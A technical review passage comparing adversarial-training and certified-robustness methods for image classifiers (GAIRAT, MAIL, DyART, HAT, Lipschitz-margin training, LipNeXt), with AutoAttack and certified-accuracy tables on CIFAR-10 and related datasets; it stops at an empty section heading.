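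This also explains why more PGD steps didn't expose the problem. Extra steps bring the attack closer to the highest cross-entropy loss, which in the example is the wrong place to look. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps and saw the results settle, but that only means the attack had stopped improving on its own loss. They also tried five random starts of 40 steps each, which cut GAIRAT's lead at the end of training from 7.0 points to 4.2.

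Hitaj and colleagues trace the weakness to the weights, which bias the network toward certain pictures by rescaling their loss. This could happen because a picture with almost no weight does little to push the true class's logit far above the rest. But small logits can't be the full explanation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *RobustBench* (2021) that most networks with l-infinity robustness are underconfident, meaning they assign their predictions probabilities lower than their actual accuracy, yet ordinary PGD still works reasonably well on many of them.

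On the other two networks, multiplying the logits by 10 probably caused the rounding problem that dividing them had fixed in Atzmon and colleagues' case. A logit gap of 2, for example, becomes 20, which is large enough to cause it. The 22-point jump for friendly adversarial training is hard to explain otherwise.

### AutoAttack without extra data

Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, but Wang and colleagues did. They trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 alone, using two architectures, and attacked the networks at 8/255. These are the averages:

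| Network and training method | Unperturbed pictures | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| ResNet-18, GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 87.80% | 49.43% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
| Wide ResNet, GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 45.57% | 40.30% |

GAIRAT leads by 6 to 9 points under PGD and trails by 8 to 12 under AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner results support the explanation above. That attack reduces the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class instead of raising cross-entropy, and it is weaker than PGD on the adversarially trained networks but 13 to 15 points stronger on GAIRAT.

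The pattern also appeared on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. GAIRAT had 64.67% robust accuracy under PGD and 37.00% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training had 54.76% and 46.58%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, GAIRAT had lower robust accuracy than adversarial training under both attacks.

### AutoAttack with 500,000 extra pictures

Zhang and colleagues published a much higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 59.64%, for a network called GAIR-RST, but it trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 pictures from the internet that another classifier had labeled. The right baseline is robust self-training (RST), which used the same extra pictures and architecture without margin weights and reached 59.53%.

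Even the 0.11-point difference isn't a clean comparison. According to Zhang and colleagues' code repository, the attack on GAIR-RST had a limit of 0.031, while the attack on the baseline had a slightly larger limit of 8/255, or about 0.0314.

The loss is also different. RST uses the TRADES penalty, which GAIR-RST computes twice for each picture, once with a PGD example and once with a Carlini–Wagner example. It multiplies the first by w and the second by 1 − w, so a picture near the boundary relies mostly on PGD and one far from it mostly on Carlini–Wagner. Because the two weights always add up to 1, no picture loses influence, and the result is little evidence of whether GAIRAT's original weighting works. If anything, training on Carlini–Wagner examples fixed a weakness in the original method.

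### Weights from probabilities

Wang and colleagues blamed GAIRAT's failure on the step count and proposed a measure based on the network's output probabilities instead. Their probabilistic margin is

PM = p_y − max_{j≠y} p_j,

the true class's probability minus the highest of the others. It is zero on the decision boundary and negative for a misclassified input. Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), normally computes it on the PGD example and sets the weight, before normalization, to

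w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(PM − β))).

Here β is the value of PM at which the weight is one half, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls around it.

The probabilistic margin is continuous, so it can separate pictures that have the same step count. But like the logit margin, it depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes and a logit gap of 0.5, the probabilistic margin is 0.24, and multiplying the logits by 10 raises it to 0.99. Wang and colleagues call it path-independent because it depends only on where PGD ends. But if PGD gets stuck and ends at the wrong point, the margin still makes a vulnerable picture look safe.

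They applied both kinds of weight to three training methods. Besides adversarial training and TRADES, they used MART, a 2020 method that already has weights of its own. MART adds a TRADES-like penalty and multiplies it by 1 − p_y, computed on the unperturbed picture. A picture whose true class has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.7. These are the robust accuracies of ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack, all without extra data:

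| Base method | No added weights | Step count | Probabilistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.90% | 36.32% | 44.10% |
| MART | 48.40% | 46.00% | 47.20% |
| TRADES | 48.10% | 44.40% | 50.60% |

(The paper gives two figures for GAIRAT on this architecture, 36.32% here and 33.35% in the earlier comparison.)

Weights from step counts lowered robust accuracy in all three cases. The probabilistic margin did better than the step count each time, but it beat the unweighted method only with TRADES. With adversarial training, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with step counts. Under 100 steps of PGD, the same weights seemed to raise accuracy from 48.91% to 55.25%. On the larger network, weighting likewise raised accuracy by 9.4 points under PGD but lowered it by 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

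MART's weights are harder to judge because MART also changes the adversarial loss, which could account for part of its gains. Without extra data, it beat adversarial training by 3.5 points on ResNet-18 and 2.9 on the larger network, where TRADES was two points ahead of MART. With the 500,000 extra pictures, MART's published robust accuracy was 65.04%, compared with 62.5% for RST, but under AutoAttack MART scored 56.29%, below RST's 59.53%.

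### Is the gain with TRADES real?

MAIL with TRADES was 2.5 points more robust than TRADES alone on ResNet-18. On the larger network, the gain was 0.5 points, from 53.40% to 53.90%. That is not much more than the variation between training runs. The gain was 3.4 points on SVHN, and there was no gain on CIFAR-100.

MAIL's weights are much milder with TRADES than with adversarial training. For TRADES, Wang and colleagues set γ = 2 and β = 0, so the largest possible weight is only 7.4 times the smallest. For adversarial training they set γ = 10 and β = −0.5, and the ratio can exceed three million. MAIL also leaves the ordinary cross-entropy term of TRADES unweighted, so every image keeps some influence. But mild weights alone aren't enough, because Wang and colleagues used the same settings with MART and MART's robust accuracy fell.

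The gain doesn't depend much on using a continuous weight either. When Wang and colleagues replaced the smooth function with a rule that gave each picture a weight of either 0.2 or 0.8, robust accuracy with TRADES was 50.30%, only 0.3 points lower.

The weights may mainly have changed the balance between robustness and accuracy on unperturbed pictures (clean accuracy). With TRADES on ResNet-18, the weights raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.2, from 84.00% to 81.84%. With MART, robust accuracy fell by 1.2 points and clean accuracy rose by 1.8. TRADES already has a setting that controls this balance. To test whether the weights add anything, one could adjust TRADES until its clean accuracy matches MAIL's and then run AutoAttack on both.

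### How the researchers responded

Zhang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that GAIRAT "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". They argue that nobody can expect training against one attack to protect against all others, and suggest adding more attacks to the training. In their repository, they invite others to attack the GAIR-RST network.

The general point is fair, but it doesn't explain the size of the loss. Ordinary adversarial training also uses only PGD, yet on ResNet-18 its robust accuracy was just 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 21 points for GAIRAT. Both attacks also had the same perturbation limit, so PGD could have produced the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

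*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that a picture that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another, so giving it a low weight can remove protection it still needs. The paper proposes keeping the total weight of each picture the same and shifting weight only between the picture and its own adversarial versions. It reports better results than both global weighting and ordinary adversarial training when the test attack differs from the training attack.

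Two later papers also criticize the earlier weights before proposing their own. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that existing schemes fail to give significant robustness against stronger attacks, whether or not the attacker has access to the network's internals. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) objects that most of the weights are based on heuristics and geometric intuition and have no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had already acknowledged, when presenting their own formula, that the choice of the best weight function was an open question.

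## Do later methods that move the boundary directly hold up?

GAIRAT and MAIL weight each training picture by a rough substitute for its margin. DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training) works on the margin more directly. It searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary and calculates how changing the network's weights would move that point. Xu and colleagues introduced the method in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* and tested it with AutoAttack from the start, so weak attacks didn't inflate their figures as they had many earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DyART's robust accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training.

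### The speed of the boundary

As the weights change during training, each picture's margin grows or shrinks at some speed. Let φ be the logit margin, x̂ the boundary point nearest to the picture, θ the weights and θ′ the rate at which training changes them. Xu and colleagues prove that the margin changes at the speed

s = (∇θφ(x̂) · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖,

with the dual norm in the denominator. As in the rate that Ding and colleagues derived for MMA, the denominator converts a rise in the logit margin at x̂ into a distance. Their formula didn't cover the l-infinity norm, but this one does.

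An update that protects one picture can make another easier to attack. In the linear classifier from earlier, raising b moves the boundary away from every picture of the positive class and toward every picture of the negative class at the same speed.

To see how often this happens, Xu and colleagues ran one step of adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 pictures and calculated the boundary's speed for each correctly classified picture. They did this on two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with ordinary training and no robustness, and the other with adversarial training and 42% robust accuracy under PGD. Among pictures with margins below 8/255, 28.8% on the first network and 29.4% on the second had the boundary moving closer to them, even though the step was training on those pictures.

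These figures come from a single batch and cover only pictures where FAB found a boundary point that passed a check for being locally nearest. Some conflict is probably unavoidable, as the linear example suggests. On the first network, DyART reduced the share of shrinking margins among the most vulnerable pictures from 29.2% to 15.3%.

Over a full training run, the share of conflicts fell with both DyART and adversarial training, but it was consistently lower with DyART. Both networks also became more robust on training pictures than on test pictures, so fewer conflicts in training don't guarantee larger margins on new pictures.

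### A cost for small margins

DyART's loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed pictures plus a cost, multiplied by a weight λ, for each correctly classified picture whose margin R is below a threshold r₀:

h(R) = (1/α) · e^(−αR).

A picture whose margin R is at least r₀ adds nothing to the loss. Below r₀, increasing R reduces the loss fastest when R is small, so if an update has to increase one picture's margin at another's expense, minimizing the loss favors the picture closer to the boundary. A larger α makes this effect stronger.

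To lower the loss, DyART raises φ at the boundary point x̂ with a weight of e^(−αR)/‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖. Suppose two pictures have the same margin, but the gradient norms at their boundary points are 5 and 50. Raising φ by 1 moves the boundary 0.2 away from the first picture and 0.02 away from the second, so DyART gives the first ten times the weight. MMA doesn't divide by the gradient norm.

### The soft boundary

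FAB is too slow for training because it linearizes the boundary with every other class separately, at a cost that grows with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues therefore blend the rivals' logits, as MMA does. They define

Φ = z_y − (1/β) · log Σⱼ≠y e^(βzⱼ),

and search for the nearest point where Φ is zero. This soft boundary needs only one linearization per search step, whatever the number of classes.

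With β = 1, Φ would be the negative of MMA's soft logit margin loss. Xu and colleagues use β = 5, which for ten classes reduces the largest possible gap between Φ and the exact logit margin from 2.2 to 0.44. In the earlier example, with a true logit of 5 and nine rivals at 4, the picture is on the wrong side of MMA's soft boundary but on the right side of DyART's, with Φ = 0.56.

Xu and colleagues say that increasing the distance to the soft boundary will also increase the real margin. Strictly, it raises only a lower bound on the margin, and the margin itself can fall while that bound rises.

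The search is also approximate. At the nearest boundary point in l-infinity, φ can't depend on any pixel that moved less than the maximum. Otherwise, an attacker could move that pixel further without increasing the l-infinity norm and use the gain to shrink the whole perturbation. A 20-step search doesn't meet this condition, so Xu and colleagues don't enforce it in training. They check only that the point lies close to the boundary and that the pixels with the largest change moved in a useful direction. About 95% of the points pass, and the trainer discards the rest. DyART therefore pushes the boundary back at points that may not be the nearest ones.

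Even with these shortcuts, a DyART training step took 1,171 milliseconds on a ResNet-18, compared with 531 for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. DyART also needs a burn-in period of ordinary training, because an image has no margin to enlarge until the network classifies it correctly.

### Results at five perturbation limits

Xu and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 network in the next table without extra data, using the same 28-layer wide ResNet architecture. They also used weight averaging, keeping a running average of each network's weights during training and testing the network with the averaged weights. AWP, one of the baselines, is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the weights as well as the images. The columns after the first give robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

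| Training method | Unperturbed | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| AWP | 84.27% | 78.33% | 70.82% | 53.92% | 35.24% | 20.40% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 19.01% | 7.55% |
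| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 77.65% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 31.57% | 16.98% |
| DyART (α = 3, r₀ = 16/255) | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |
| DyART (α = 5, r₀ = 20/255) | 83.94% | 77.79% | 70.77% | 54.39% | 37.59% | 23.61% |

The first DyART row is the paper's main result. DyART's lead over adversarial training grows from 0.1 points at 2/255 to 4.7 at 16/255, and the two have almost the same accuracy on unperturbed pictures. DyART beats TRADES by 0.4 points at 8/255 and loses to it at 12/255 and 16/255, but is 2.6 points more accurate on unperturbed pictures.

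The second DyART row, from the paper's appendix, beats TRADES in every column, though by only about 0.1 points at limits up to 8/255. Xu and colleagues published twelve settings of DyART for this architecture and one of TRADES. Tuning TRADES as thoroughly might close gaps that small, but it would be less likely to close the two-point gap at 16/255.

MMA does worse than adversarial training at all five limits, which weakens the claim that it does better on average over many limits. GAIRAT and MAIL also do worse than their unweighted baselines at 8/255.

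Xu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with group normalization instead of batch normalization. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 50.03% for DyART, 49.29% for TRADES and 46.27% for adversarial training. DyART was again more accurate than TRADES on unperturbed pictures, by one point.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the networks were ResNet-18s with weight averaging and no extra data:

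| Training method | Unperturbed | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.09% | 38.82% | 30.18% | 16.46% | 7.74% | 3.05% |
| TRADES | 46.68% | 37.84% | 29.85% | 16.76% | 8.97% | 4.43% |
| MART | 45.51% | 36.68% | 29.15% | 17.79% | 9.91% | 5.31% |
| DyART | 49.71% | 39.30% | 30.69% | 18.02% | 10.08% | 5.65% |

DyART has the highest accuracy in every column. MART is within 0.4 points of it for perturbations of 8/255 and larger, but is four points less accurate on unperturbed images.

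### Where the gain comes from

The exponential weighting makes little difference to robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255. With α = 3 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a picture at the boundary gets only 1.2 times the weight of one 16/255 away. When Xu and colleagues set α to zero, which gives both pictures equal weight, robust accuracy at this limit was 54.78%, compared with 54.69% in the main result.

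Raising α mostly shifts robustness from large perturbation limits to small ones, as expected from the cost function. With the other settings fixed, increasing α from 0 to 8 raised robust accuracy at 2/255 from 78.68% to 79.84% but lowered it at 16/255 from 21.55% to 20.08%. Accuracy on unperturbed pictures rose by 1.3 points.

With α = 0, DyART's loss falls at a constant rate up to the threshold, as MMA's does. Yet DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was more than ten points higher than MMA's. The different thresholds, 16/255 for DyART and 32/255 for MMA, don't explain the gap, since DyART still had 53.50% robust accuracy in a run with a threshold of 32/255 and α = 5. Other possible explanations include the factor that converts logits into distance, the tighter soft boundary and the different search for boundary points. Xu and colleagues didn't test these separately.

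Weight averaging can't easily explain the differences within the tables, because every network used it. But the DyART experiments include no run without it, so they don't show how much it adds to the absolute figures. The VGG-16 re-test by Brooks and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of weight averaging either, because it also changed the architecture.

Extra data had a much larger effect than the margin objective. Xu and colleagues trained the same architecture with 10 million additional pictures generated by a diffusion model. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89%, and accuracy on unperturbed pictures rose from 85.55% to 93.69%. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since the new run lasted 1,200 epochs instead of 200. Still, the 9.2-point gain in robust accuracy is about six times DyART's lead over adversarial training without extra data. At 16/255, the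 additional pictures raised robust accuracy by only 2 points.

### When the boundary is too far away

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found almost the opposite problem. They report that adversarial training moves the boundary farther away than necessary in certain adversarial directions, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

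Suppose the boundary is 9/255 away from a picture in one direction and 25/255 away in another. The margin is the smaller distance, 9/255, so the picture is safe at a limit of 8/255. Moving the farther part of the boundary in to 12/255 wouldn't change the margin, but it would give some space back to the neighboring class, whose pictures may lie there.

Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), tries to do this by adding deliberately mislabeled examples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it as TRADES with one more term in the loss. For each image x, HAT uses PGD to find a perturbation δ and adds x + 2δ as a helper example, labeled with the class that a non-robust network predicts for x + δ. If that network mistakes a perturbed cat for a dog, HAT trains the new network to keep its output for x + δ close to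 its output for the original cat, but to classify x + 2δ as a dog. The boundary should then lie between x + δ and x + 2δ.

This finding is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, who measured the distance to the nearest boundary point, because excess distance can build up in other directions around the same picture. Adversarial training could leave the boundary too close to some pictures and too far from others.

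DyART's own results also show that pushing the boundary too far can lower accuracy on unperturbed pictures while hardly improving robustness at 8/255. With α = 0 and λ = 1,000, raising the threshold from 16/255 to 20/255 moved robust accuracy at 8/255 from 54.78% to 54.82%. Accuracy rose 3.3 points at 16/255 but fell 2.9 points on unperturbed pictures.

The best evidence for HAT comes from the RobustBench leaderboards, which list HAT next to adversarially trained networks with the same architecture and the same number of generated pictures, one million. All these results are at 8/255:

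| Data set and architecture | Training method | Unperturbed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer wide ResNet | No helper examples | 87.33% | 60.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer wide ResNet | HAT | 88.16% | 60.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | No helper examples | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | HAT | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | No helper examples | 56.87% | 28.50% |
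| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | HAT | 61.50% | 28.88% |

HAT is 0.8 to 4.6 points more accurate on unperturbed images, and its robust accuracy is slightly higher in each pair. The pairs come from different research groups, so other training details could account for part of the difference. But the results fit the claim that HAT improves accuracy without giving up robustness.

The case for HAT is weaker without extra data. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT at 84.90% on unperturbed images and 49.08% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, and at 86.12% and 51.75% for a 34-layer wide ResNet. The original TRADES network, also a 34-layer wide ResNet, is at 84.92% and 53.08% on RobustBench, though its perturbation limit was slightly smaller. HAT's wide ResNet is therefore 1.2 points more accurate on unperturbed images than the TRADES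 network and 1.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

### Newer work on the boundary

Several later papers raise the same concern about excess distance. In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) also blame a large, unnecessary increase in distance along adversarial directions and propose training for a moderate margin instead.

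RPAT++, from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), is meant to make the network's response change smoothly as the perturbation grows. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best RPAT++ checkpoint had 51.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.72% for ReBAT, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. By the end of training, the difference was 0.01 points (50.71% against 50.70%). RPAT++ was also 0.5 to 0.7 points more accurate on unperturbed images.

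The same experiment included a version of ReBAT that used a larger perturbation, 10/255, in the later part of training. Its robust accuracy rose by 0.2 points at the best checkpoint and 0.4 at the end, while accuracy on unperturbed pictures fell by 4.5 and 3.2 points. As with DyART's higher threshold, pushing the boundary farther out sacrificed a lot of accuracy on unperturbed pictures for very little robustness at 8/255.

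*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt DyART's preference for the smallest margins. It analyzes adversarial training on a mixture of normal and hard examples and proves that, under its assumptions, adding more hard examples to the training set raises ordinary accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. Hard examples probably overlap with small-margin ones, though the two aren't the same. If the result carries over to real pictures, giving more weight to the pictures nearest the boundary could lower robust accuracy on hard pictures. DyART's experiments with α vary the weights too little to test this, since even α = 8 gives a picture at the boundary only 1.7 times the weight of one at 16/255.

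*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) provides independent measurements of the test pictures' distances to the boundary for many RobustBench networks, using FAB without a perturbation limit. In most of the l-infinity robust networks, these distances were strongly correlated with the logit margins. The paper names two exceptions on CIFAR-10, which appear from their labels to be the MMA and DyART networks. Both methods train on distances in input space, which may be why their logit margins track those distances less closely. A defense that ranks pictures by logit margin, as MAIL does with probabilities, would then be a poor match for either network.

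### Against adversarial training with generated data

As of April 2026, DyART was 18th of 99 networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, and the best HAT network was 21st. The leading network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, almost ten points more than DyART, but it was also much larger and used 300 million generated pictures. A fairer comparison keeps to the 28-layer wide ResNet that DyART used:

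| Training method | Generated pictures | Unperturbed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 1 million | 88.16% | 60.97% |
| Adversarial training, 2021 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.44% |
| DyART | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Adversarial training with a modified TRADES-type loss, 2024 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |

DyART beats the 2021 network with a tenth as many generated pictures, but its pictures came from a newer generator. The 2023 network, which uses pictures from the same line of research, is 3.4 points more robust than DyART and 1.3 points less accurate on unperturbed pictures.

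This gap doesn't show that the margin objective is worse. The 2023 network had twice as many generated pictures, and Xu and colleagues say that work of this kind also used more epochs and sometimes larger batches. They reused most of their earlier settings for DyART because they lacked the computing power to tune it further. DyART may also balance ordinary and robust accuracy differently, since its accuracy on unperturbed pictures equals that of the leading network. Lowering that accuracy might make it somewhat more robust, but in the experiments without extra data, changing α reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by only 0.9 points.

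It is unclear whether DyART's 1.5-point lead over adversarial training holds with generated data. Testing this would require training both methods on the same images for the same number of epochs. Xu and colleagues don't report an adversarial training baseline that matches DyART in this way, and the leaderboard doesn't contain one.

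## What do certified margin methods guarantee?

A better attack could still lower DyART's robust accuracy and most of the other figures given so far. Certified margin methods avoid this by training the network to maximize a provable lower bound on the margin.

### From logit margin to input margin

The cheapest certificates use a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the network's outputs can change. If F(x) is the vector of logits, then for every input x and perturbation δ

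‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that the l2 margin of a correctly classified picture is then at least

g / (√2 · L),

where g is the logit margin. A perturbation of length r moves the logit vector by at most Lr. At best, the attacker splits this movement equally between lowering the true class's logit and raising a rival's. Each then changes by Lr/√2, which closes the gap by √2·Lr. If g is larger than that, the label can't change.

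Suppose L is 1, the true class's logit is 2.0 and the highest other logit is 1.4. The logit margin is 0.6, so the input margin is at least 0.6/1.414 = 0.424, or about 108/255.

For the linear classifier from earlier, with a score of 10 and a true margin of 2, the tightness of the bound depends on how the score is split between the network's two logits. If the logits are half the score and minus half the score, L is 3.54 and the certificate is exactly 2. If they are the score and a constant zero, L is 5 and the certificate is only 1.41, although the decision boundary is the same. The second certificate is smaller than the true margin because the bound covers the case where both logits move against the true class, but one of these logits is constant.

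### Lipschitz-margin training

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1. But the product can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

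On a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues got a median certificate of 0.012, while DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.97. Most of this gap came from the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

Lipschitz-margin training raises the logit margin and lowers the network's Lipschitz constant, L, at the same time. Before computing the loss, the trainer adds √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class, where c is the margin the defender wants. With L = 1 and c = 0.5, each wrong logit goes up by 0.71, so the true class has to lead by more than that to stay ahead. Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one picture to each batch. If c is too large, the network does best by giving the same output for every picture.

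This training raised the median certificate to 1.02. This lower bound on the new network's median margin exceeds DeepFool's upper bound of 0.97 for the ordinary network, so the median margin grew, and no later attack can overturn that result. The certificates also became much tighter, with DeepFool's perturbations on the new network typically 1.72 times as long as the certificates.

The guarantee was weaker on a 16-layer wide residual network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified an l2 margin above 0.029 for just over half of the test images. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the network kept 86.90% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.2 and 55.11% at 0.5, compared with 72.38% and 20.98% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 96.38%, about two points lower than with ordinary training. The attack ran for only 100 steps without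 restarts, so the accuracy gains at 0.2 and 0.5 are much less certain than the small certified margin.

Lee, Lee and Park (2020), in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, report certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for Lipschitz-margin training at the same l2 limit. The network classified 86.48% of unperturbed images correctly and 53.56% under a 100-step PGD attack. Its certified accuracy was 40.55%, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.55% and 53.56%. For their own method, BCP, the range is 48.20% to 66.23%. Both of BCP's bounds are higher, but the ranges overlap, so these figures don't prove that BCP is more robust.

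### Enlarging the linear piece

The maximum margin regularizer, from Croce and colleagues, doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. It enlarges the linear piece of a ReLU network around each picture. Let d_D be the linear margin estimate, negative if the network misclassifies the picture, and d_B the distance to the edge of the piece. The regularizer adds

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

to the training loss, where γ_B and γ_D are target distances. Suppose d_D is 0.5 and d_B is 0.2. The network is linear only up to 0.2, so that is all the certificate can guarantee. If training pushes the edge out to 0.6 and leaves d_D unchanged, the margin is exactly 0.5.

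The d_D term is close to Elsayed and colleagues' loss. When Croce and colleagues dropped the d_B term in training a one-hidden-layer MNIST network, the average certificate fell from 0.69 to 0.35, but the average perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack stayed at 1.69, so running only that attack would have shown no difference.

Croce and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer using both terms of the regularizer, and could then compute the exact l2 margin for 99.97% of test pictures, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. But on convolutional networks the share never exceeded 0.09%, so they relied on other certification methods. The regularizer helps these methods too. It enlarges the linear regions, so fewer ReLUs can switch on or off within the perturbation limit. On MNIST, an exact solver spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 pictures for an ordinary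 network and reached an answer for hardly any of them. With the regularizer, it reached an answer for nearly all of them in 35 to 79 minutes.

The next table gives results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 2/255. The middle column combines several attacks, and the last two columns cover the first 1,000 test images. The last row shows Wong and Kolter's method, which trains directly on a provable bound on the loss.

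| Training method | Unperturbed | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.37% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 72.96% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Maximum margin regularizer | 65.39% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Regularizer with adversarial training | 64.62% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 61.09% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

Wong and Kolter's network is provably more robust than the adversarially trained one on these pictures, because its certified accuracy of 52.0% is higher than the other network's 47.5% accuracy under attack. The regularizer combined with adversarial training has a certified accuracy of 45.8%, just too low to prove the same. With an l2 limit of 0.1, adversarial training alone had higher accuracy under attack, at 64.2% compared with 56.1% for the combination. But its certified accuracy was 0%, compared with 46.7% for the combination, so either network could be more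 robust.

Sometimes the certified lower bound on robust accuracy equals the upper bound found by attack. On MNIST, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, both bounds for the combination were 96.4%, so this is its exact robust accuracy on the 1,000 images tested.

### The best certified results on CIFAR-10

Newer methods build the Lipschitz constant into the architecture instead of estimating it afterward. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Every layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the product. The trainer only has to enlarge the logit margin. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe the usual loss for L = 1 as

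max(0, √2·ε − g).

For ε = 108/255, this is zero once the logit margin reaches 0.6. The network can't reach this margin by scaling up its logits, because that would raise L above 1. Fixing L also limits stretching, which the feature-space defenses did not do.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, a network of this kind. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced convolutions with shifts of the image features and trained much larger networks. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three l2 limits. It also includes AOL, an older method that still leads at the largest limit without extra data. These certificates are deterministic, whereas randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

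| Network | Generated pictures | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
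| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy has improved a lot since 2018. In Croce and colleagues' experiments, the best certified accuracy at an l2 limit of 0.1 was 51.0%, from a model trained with Wong and Kolter's method that had 59.76% accuracy on unperturbed pictures. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has 73.2% certified accuracy at a larger limit of 0.14, and is 25 points more accurate on unperturbed pictures.

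Making LipNeXt larger without extra data improved accuracy on unperturbed pictures but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger limits. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting on a small data set, so they added generated pictures. The extra pictures helped a lot, as they did with DyART. BRONet gained 12 points of certified accuracy at 108/255, far more than the 1.3-point gap between it and the best LipNeXt with generated data.

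### What a stronger attack can change

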